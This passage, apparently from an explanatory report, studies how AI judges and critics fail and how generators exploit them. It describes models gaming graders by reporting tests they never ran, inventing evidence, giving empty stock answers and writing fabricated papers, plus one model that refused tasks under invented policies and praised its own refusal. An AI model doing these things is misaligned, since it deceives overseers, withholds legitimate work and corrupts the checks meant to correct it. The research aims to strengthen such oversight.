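Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

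Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge overrated most models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, it would penalise a generator for answering those questions correctly.

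A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

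*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge, grade work against written criteria. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect unstated grading conventions or disagreement between the human raters, and the data are not enough to distinguish these causes from shared training.

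### What a second checker adds

Shared errors reduce the value of adding another checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults.

If the misses are correlated, the result is higher. Let m be the share of faults that each checker misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. For two yes-or-no outcomes with the same rate, the correlation is defined as

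ρ = (share both miss − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

Rearranging this gives

share both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each checker misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of faults, three times as many as if they were independent. The second checker catches only 40% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 80%. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them, and the pair misses 20% of faults, the same as one checker alone.

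*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives realistic values for the correlation. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In the example above, the average correlation would leave 10.2% of faults undetected, and the lowest and highest would leave about 6.6% and 13.6%. These percentages are only illustrative, because misses in code review may be more or less correlated than errors about sentences.

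Kohli converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and in two other tests of the same kind the best member beat the panel.

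Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Difficulty accounted for only a small part of the panel's shortfall, though part of the overlap could arise because some questions are hard or ambiguous for everybody. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

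Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. This is compatible with the finding that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, because reasoning may stop a judge from favouring its own answer while leading several judges to the same wrong conclusion.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on work closer to ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Pairing one review by that model with one by another developer's model found 56.7%, so even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths.

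The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The pair's advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A smaller outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that had written the work. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews and excluded one set of 30 reviews because its origin was uncertain.

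A developer choosing a checker therefore has to consider its skill and how far its errors overlap with the generator's. The model's brand is a poor guide to either. Testing each candidate on a labelled sample of the generator's own mistakes would show how many it catches and whether all the candidates miss some of the same ones.

### Making the verdict depend on evidence

The easiest way to encourage real checking is to ask for it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of two models that reviewed research manuscripts, recommends prompts that ask for verification as the default, but does not treat them as a complete solution. It concludes that current models may be useful for writing comments under human supervision, but not for scoring papers, screening them or checking their figures. Instructions also fell short with the gpt-oss judge, which was told to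 verify but mostly did not.

Another common measure is to start the review in a new session, so that the checker doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. In Song's data this made little difference. The F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a checker whose whole review is organised around evidence. It assesses agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding and buying a recommended face wash. An agent leaves a list of its actions, a long series of screenshots and a closing message, which may describe a purchase that never happened. A checker that relies on the message will approve the work, and agents' write-ups can mislead reviewers in teams of agents in the same way.

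The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it has access to what the agent did. When Rosset and colleagues let a model write and apply the criteria in a single step, it tended to fit them to the agent's behaviour. A checker that wrote its criteria first would list back-to-back meetings, overlapping requests and an empty calendar as cases to test before it read the code for the booking function.

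For each criterion, it then rates every screenshot for relevance and examines the most relevant ones. Some older checkers look only at the last few screenshots, so they can miss a mistake in the middle of a long task. Others put dozens of screenshots into a single request, where the decisive one is easy to overlook.

The Universal Verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the list of actions and then with the screenshots. When the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the screenshots take precedence. If the agent claims to have bought the face wash but the screenshots show an abandoned basket, the second score will be lower. Developers can also detect rubber-stamping by comparing the two scores, because a checker whose scores never change when the evidence contradicts the agent isn't using the evidence.

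In a further step, the checker looks for harmful extras that no list of criteria would cover, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for. Finally, the checker gives separate verdicts on how well the agent worked and on whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may do well on the first and fail the second.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older checkers, WebJudge and WebVoyager, using human judgments as ground truth. One set of 140 tasks came from their own annotators and another of 106 from an outside company. The table gives false acceptances as a share of the failed tasks and false rejections as a share of the successful ones.

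| Checker | Model | False acceptance, internal / outside set | False rejection, internal / outside set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |

Giving the older checkers a stronger model greatly reduced their false acceptances, but they also rejected more successful work. Their agreement with people improved only modestly, and WebJudge's got worse on the internal set. The Universal Verifier used the same model and agreed with people more closely than either older checker did, so its design accounts for much of the difference. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better criteria produced about half of the improvement during development.

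The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the checker was refined using the internal set over 32 experiments. The 8% on the outside set is a better guide to new tasks. The checker also rejects nearly a third of successful work. In training, these rejections would withhold many deserved rewards, and a company using the checker to screen finished tasks would have to repeat or recheck a lot of good work.

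A lenient checker can make an agent seem much more capable than it is. On 594 website tasks, the agent Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% according to the WebVoyager checker, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

A checker that writes its criteria first can still share the generator's mistakes. It will write its own mistaken beliefs into the criteria, and running the code will then seem to confirm that a faulty function is right. The criteria need to come from the customer's instructions or from someone who knows what the customer wants, and a model that makes different errors can check the criteria.

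People also approve work they haven't fully checked. The outside annotators judged each task on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after its reasoning showed a problem they had missed. Some may have deferred to the checker without looking at the screenshots again, but the experiment did not measure this.

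## How a generator learns to win approval without doing better work

When training rewards a generator based on a checker's verdicts, the generator can learn to produce more work that the checker wrongly accepts. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because the training algorithm responds only to the reward.

### Why training finds the checker's errors

The generator's reward for a piece of work is the work's correctness plus the checker's error. If a correct function counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, a false acceptance adds 1 to the reward and a false rejection subtracts 1. Training favours whatever raises the reward, whether that is better work or more false acceptances.

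Suppose an honest attempt at the booking function is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right functions and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Now suppose the judge accepts 95% of wrong functions when the generator describes them in a certain way, such as by confidently reporting tests it never ran. A generator that does this scores 0.95 even if none of its functions work. A generator whose functions were all correct would score only 0.90, because the judge rejects 10% of correct functions.

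In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each manner of writing by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If the persuasive manner starts out in 1% of attempts, it takes over within ten rounds:

| Round | Persuasive attempts | Average reward | Right functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.35 | 30% |
| 5 | 63% | 0.73 | 11% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.95 | 0.1% |

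More generally, let a be the share of work that is right, t the share of right work that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then

average reward = at + (1 − a)f.

A right answer earns t − f more than a wrong one on average. In the example, this advantage is 0.8 at first. As wrong answers become more convincing, f rises and the advantage shrinks, reaching zero when f = t.

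*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same quantities to show how far approval can exceed accuracy. The gap is (1 − a)f − a(1 − t), which is at most 1 − a. If a generator is right 95% of the time, its approval rate can exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points. The gap can be much larger for a generator working at the edge of its ability, because it is wrong more often.

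### Early evidence from human feedback

Researchers first measured this effect with reward models, which learn to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. When they optimised a generator against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

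They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the generator's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model. The curves followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly further optimisation undoes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance no improvement remains. Larger proxies and more training labels led to better gold scores. Larger generators gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more.

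Purely random errors would not produce the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some outputs would be selected because their noise happened to be high, but outputs with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average. The errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as growing larger on unusual outputs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same training also misleads people. They trained one generator to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards from models of human judgment. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

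Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge the work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose after the generator was trained, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
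| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But those programs were more tangled, so the students had to rely on their tests. Faulty programs often passed all of them. When answering questions, the trained generator invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

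When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the generator became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Reviewers with more time might have caught more of the errors.

### How generators exploit model judges

Zhou found the same pattern with a model as the judge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. After two rounds, its approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The advantage of a right answer over a wrong one, t − f, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

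Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a format that suppressed reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only about nine points. Chance also matters, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the generator has produced it. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

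Some exploits contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this, as described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, when a generator's outputs collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens during training. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the correct answer to compare against, yet it kept rewarding stock phrases that only announced a solution. On one set of questions, it accepted ten kinds of near-empty response 51% of the time on average. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted them 9% of the time, so a larger judge isn't always safer. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on those questions, though o1 accepted one kind 10.8% of the time on another set.

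In other cases the generator misrepresents the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the generators eventually earned nearly full marks from them while the gold judge's scores fell. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the gold judge's scores rose too, so the generators appeared to have improved.

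Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of these generators, a small Llama model. In every one, the model refused to do the task, cited an invented policy that forbade it, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Approval from a stronger judge, or from one not used in training, therefore can't replace checking the work against ground truth.

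A generator can also learn to use the terms a judge rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which an optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The new instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble that was full of these terms but added no substance.

Developers often try to limit such tricks with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions and compared the judge's marks with those of three stronger models. They looked at criteria that the judge had started marking as met since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in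 medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Such a judge might credit the booking function with handling both overlapping and back-to-back meetings when it handles only overlapping ones.

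Marking answers more accurately against a rubric does not make up for what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. These comparisons rely on other models' judgments, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

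Judges can be easy to mislead even before any training against them. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write research papers with invented results and three other models review them. They set the passing score using real submissions to a machine-learning conference that accepts about 32% of papers. The reviewers accepted 82% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, or 67% under a slightly stricter threshold. One reviewer, o3, often gave a paper a passing score even when it raised a concern about the paper's integrity.

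Jiang and colleagues then added a check for fabrication to the review, using a mix of real and invented papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The warnings had little effect on the reviewers' scores. The generator had no feedback from the reviewers, so training it against them could make the problem worse.

### Tests that agents write

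A confident explanation cannot sway a software test, but somebody has to write the test. In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write programs that accept every valid solution to a task and reject all others. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. The invalid solutions included 798 deliberate exploits, which took advantage of missing checks, faked signs of success or interfered with the test.

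Depending on which model wrote them, the programs accepted 21–70% of valid solutions, rejected 79–96% of invalid ones and accepted 1–14% of the exploits. Those written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted 67% of valid solutions and 7% of exploits.

A useful test must accept valid solutions as well as resist exploits. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's test programs accepted no exploits, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. One such program rejected all nine valid solutions to a credit-card task because its list of allowed tools omitted a permitted lookup. In training, a test that rejects everything gives every attempt the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from it.

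More reasoning did not reliably help. On tasks that involved choosing the right software calls, it led GPT-6 Astra's programs to accept 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and it corrected only three earlier false acceptances. Established tests also have gaps. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench because its software counted skipped tests as passed.

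### How well the remedies work

Developers can retrain the judge on the exploits they find. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, including kinds missing from their training data, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. Retraining fixes a known exploit, but the generator can still find a different one.

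Repairs to a judge can also fit the examples too closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with people on 80% of a small sample, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set.

Some newer methods keep changing the grading during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second model looks for new exploits in the generator's outputs and turns them into penalties. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures how much the training judge overrates a generator, using a stronger judge as the reference. Its proposed remedy, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the generator never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs the rubric before training begins. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large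 Models* (2026) warns that a generator and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on reward hacking that is harder to detect.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because the overlap between their errors can grow as training leads the generator to produce more wrong answers that they all accept. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different companies that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from a generator trained against a single judge. When Zhou used such a panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for a fourth judge that wasn't used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

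Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's worked much better. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the problem, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even with the generator's answer in view. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. With this kind of verdict as the reward, false acceptances stayed at zero across three runs, but accuracy did not improve.

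This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, which defeats much of the purpose of using a weaker judge to supervise a stronger generator. On programming tasks, it reduced the excess approval for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The remedy also requires answers that can be compared exactly.

Another common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the generator drifts from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a drift penalty did not prevent reward hacking.

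One reason may be that a generator can find some exploits without moving far from the starting model. Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs from an untrained generator. The gap between approval and correctness grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Choosing among 16 outputs gives a KL divergence from the starting model of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Gao and colleagues studied best-of-n selection up to a KL divergence of about 10.

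Stopping training early would help if developers knew when to stop, but they cannot tell from the reward. In the booking example, the reward rises steadily from 0.35 to 0.95 while the functions get worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers cannot find the best stopping point without ground truth. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker medical judge, the reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, but performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

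Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the generator write answers with the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the generator absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the score from the three stronger models peaked.

However, the signal cannot show what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the three stronger models preferred the untrained generator when they judged without the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test such warning signs by planting known biases in a judge, so they can tell when the generator starts to exploit them. A developer still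 needs some independently checked answers to detect biases that nobody thought to plant.

### Learned habit or deliberate deception

A generator can learn to make its work look good without any information that its answers are wrong. Deliberate deception would require it to have that information and present the work as right to convince the judge. Both can lead to a high false acceptance rate.

To tell them apart, researchers could test whether the generator could recognise the error when it wrote the answer, by asking it the same question under the same conditions but with no judge to satisfy. The conditions matter because Zhou's Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge, but only about 20% in the format that suppressed reasoning, so its success as a judge does not show that it had the right answer available when it wrote the wrong one.

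Researchers could also change what the generator is told about the judge. A fixed habit should persist even if the generator is told that the judge has the correct answers, or that nobody will check the work. If the generator misleads only judges it has been told are weak, and adapts to a weakness it did not encounter in training, deliberate deception becomes a more likely explanation. Trial and error would produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found in their Llama model, although its invented policies and praise for its own refusals may look deceptive. The model's scores surged only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, and it gave the same kind of response in every output they inspected.

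A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads this activity, to look for signs of misleading work. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to insert faults when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did little better than chance on the generators trained with ordinary rewards. Those generators may have had no deceptive state, or the probe may have detected only the deliberately trained kind.

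## Training critics to find real faults

A critic, like a generator, learns from its reward and can exploit it. Whether it learns to find real faults depends on what the developer rewards.

### What each reward teaches

If a developer rewards a critic for agreeing with the generator about the booking function, the critic gets the most reward by approving everything, because the generator submits every function as finished work. A critic rewarded for every objection will object to every function and invent a fault when it can't find one.

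Rewarding correct verdicts avoids both problems in principle, but it requires ground truth. Even then, a critic that approves everything gets nearly the maximum reward when faults are rare. A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. If a function mishandles back-to-back meetings, a critic that rejects it over an imaginary crash gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault.

Without ground truth, the developer can reward objections that a judge upholds. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of objections to real faults and 20% of objections to invented ones. The critic earns r for each upheld objection and loses s for each rejected one. On average, it receives

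real objection: 0.8r − 0.2s

invented objection: 0.2r − 0.8s.

With no penalty (s = 0), an invented objection earns 0.2r on average and silence earns nothing, so the critic scores higher by inventing objections than by staying silent. Once s exceeds r/4, inventing them scores lower than silence, while real objections remain worthwhile as long as s is below 4r. With r = 1 and s = 0.5, a real objection earns 0.7 on average and an invented one loses 0.2.

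Often the critic has only weak evidence of a fault. If the fault is real with probability p, the judge upholds the objection with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, and objecting is worthwhile when

p > (0.8s − 0.2r) / (0.6(r + s)).

With r = 1, a penalty of 0.5 makes it worthwhile to raise any fault that is more than 22% likely to be real. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1 and to 78% with a penalty of 2. A larger penalty therefore reduces false alarms but leaves more real faults unmentioned.

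These thresholds hold only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If the critic learns to invent faults convincing enough that the judge upholds 60% of them, the penalty has to exceed 1.5r. If the judge upholds invented faults as often as real ones, any penalty that discourages reporting invented faults also discourages reporting real ones. Persuading a judge of the truth can be difficult too. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly.

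### Critics trained on human judgments

Saunders and colleagues trained an early critic to imitate human-written critiques of summaries, without any reward. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, though some of the extra flaws were trivial. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with the critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

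On summaries, the model was better at recognizing that an answer had flaws than at pointing them out. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by comparing two ways of choosing between two of the model's answers. One used the model's own judgment of which answer was less likely to be flawed, and the other used a person's ratings of how serious the valid criticisms in the model's critiques were. On addition problems, the critiques were a better basis for choosing.

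This gap doesn't prove that the model left out faults it could have named. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may have rated some summaries lower because it recognised the style of writers whose summaries tended to be poor, which it could do without identifying a particular fault.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They were told to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

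The reward still came from human approval, but each rater knew of at least one real bug, so a critique that missed it was less likely to seem thorough. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about which critique was better without a known bug to refer to.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary code, although it covers only mistakes that a person had already noticed. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library involved.

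The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised.

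CriticGPT invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. When contractors started from its critique and edited it, the result was about as thorough and had fewer false claims. In general, a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The system controlled this by producing 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

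reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised.

Raising w favours longer, more thorough critiques, and lowering it favours shorter ones with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would produce the best generator, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each. They also didn't test whether a generator improves when a critic helps its human raters.

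### Critics in everyday code review

OpenAI's later code reviewer faces the same trade-off, and Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for when a comment is worth making:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, a developer needs five minutes to check a critic's comment about it, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it is more than 21% likely to be correct. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

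Giving a critic better evidence can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms, while a penalty or a length setting can only trade one for the other. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run the code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review improved its reviews further.

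Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, trains a filter to predict whether a developer will change a line of code after a reviewing model comments on it. Developers' responses to comments give the company plenty of training data without expert labels. But a fixed typo counts as much as a fixed security hole, and a developer may change the line for reasons unrelated to the comment. If developers ignore a correct warning because it is hard to act on, the filter learns to remove similar warnings.

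### Letting a validator settle the objection

An *external validator* is a source of evidence outside the generator and critic that can decide whether an objection is right, such as a program that runs tests. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, uses one to train both models. In its experiments with short biographies, training went as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
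2. The critic names statements in each biography that it expects to be false.
3. The validator, a tool called FactScore, checks that each statement appears in the biography and compares it with Wikipedia.
4. If the statement is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. If it is true, the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0.
5. Training makes each model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned 1.

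Let R(c) be 1 if the output meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The output meets every requirement when the lowest R(c) is 1, and the method relies on this. A perfect critic would always name a requirement with the lowest R(c), so checking that one requirement would be enough. A real critic misses some faults, and the generator then receives a reward of 1 for a faulty biography.

A reliable validator also removes most of the need for a penalty. The critic in the first example was rewarded for inventing faults because the judge upheld 20% of them. If the validator upholds almost none, the critic gets almost no reward for inventing them.

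When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the average share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. On programming problems, where the critic proposed test cases, one model's average benchmark score rose slightly, from 55.1 to 56.6, with 192,000 test runs. Training on a full set of tests reached 55.9 with 7.86 million runs.

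The researchers repeated the biography experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B with a critic that did not train, and again with a validator that gave random answers:

| | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic trains too | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic stays the same | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

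The generator did not improve when the verdicts were random. It became slightly more accurate with an unchanging critic than with a trained one, but partly by stating fewer facts. On the programming problems, the share of the unchanging critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the generator had learned to avoid the errors that critic looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

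Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, addressed a problem that arises when the critic can read the program it tests. If a single model writes both the program and the tests, it can earn an easy reward by writing tests that almost any program would pass. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the program from the test writer, which led to generic tests. *Code-A1* uses two separate models with opposed rewards, so the test writer can read the program. In its simplest form, the test writer's reward is

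α × share of tests that are valid + (1 − α) × share of tests that the program fails.

A test is valid if it runs, doesn't repeat another test and its expected output matches that of a reference solution. With α = 1, the test writer ended up writing trivial tests. With α = 0, it produced hard tests by chance and often predicted the wrong output. Its combined score for correct predictions and bug detection was 3.94 at α = 0, compared with 7.14 at α = 0.5.

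One program in the study, which had to find sets of three numbers that satisfied a condition, passed all the human-written tests even though it mishandled repeated numbers. The test writer learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. When the researchers hid the program from the test writer, the generator's score on one benchmark fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. Overall, though, the generator did only slightly better than one trained on human-written tests. For the smallest model, the averages were 57.0% and 56.2%, respectively.

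*Code-A1* adds its two reward terms, so a valid test that the program passes still receives 0.5 when α = 0.5. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) instead multiplies the reward by validity, so an invalid test receives nothing and a valid one is rewarded for exposing a bug.

Both methods need a reference solution. *AdverMCTS* (2026) doesn't. It rewards tests on which candidate programs give different outputs, because at least one program must be wrong. But if every candidate wrongly rejects back-to-back meetings, their outputs match and a test of that case gets no reward.

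### Checking whether the reported faults exist

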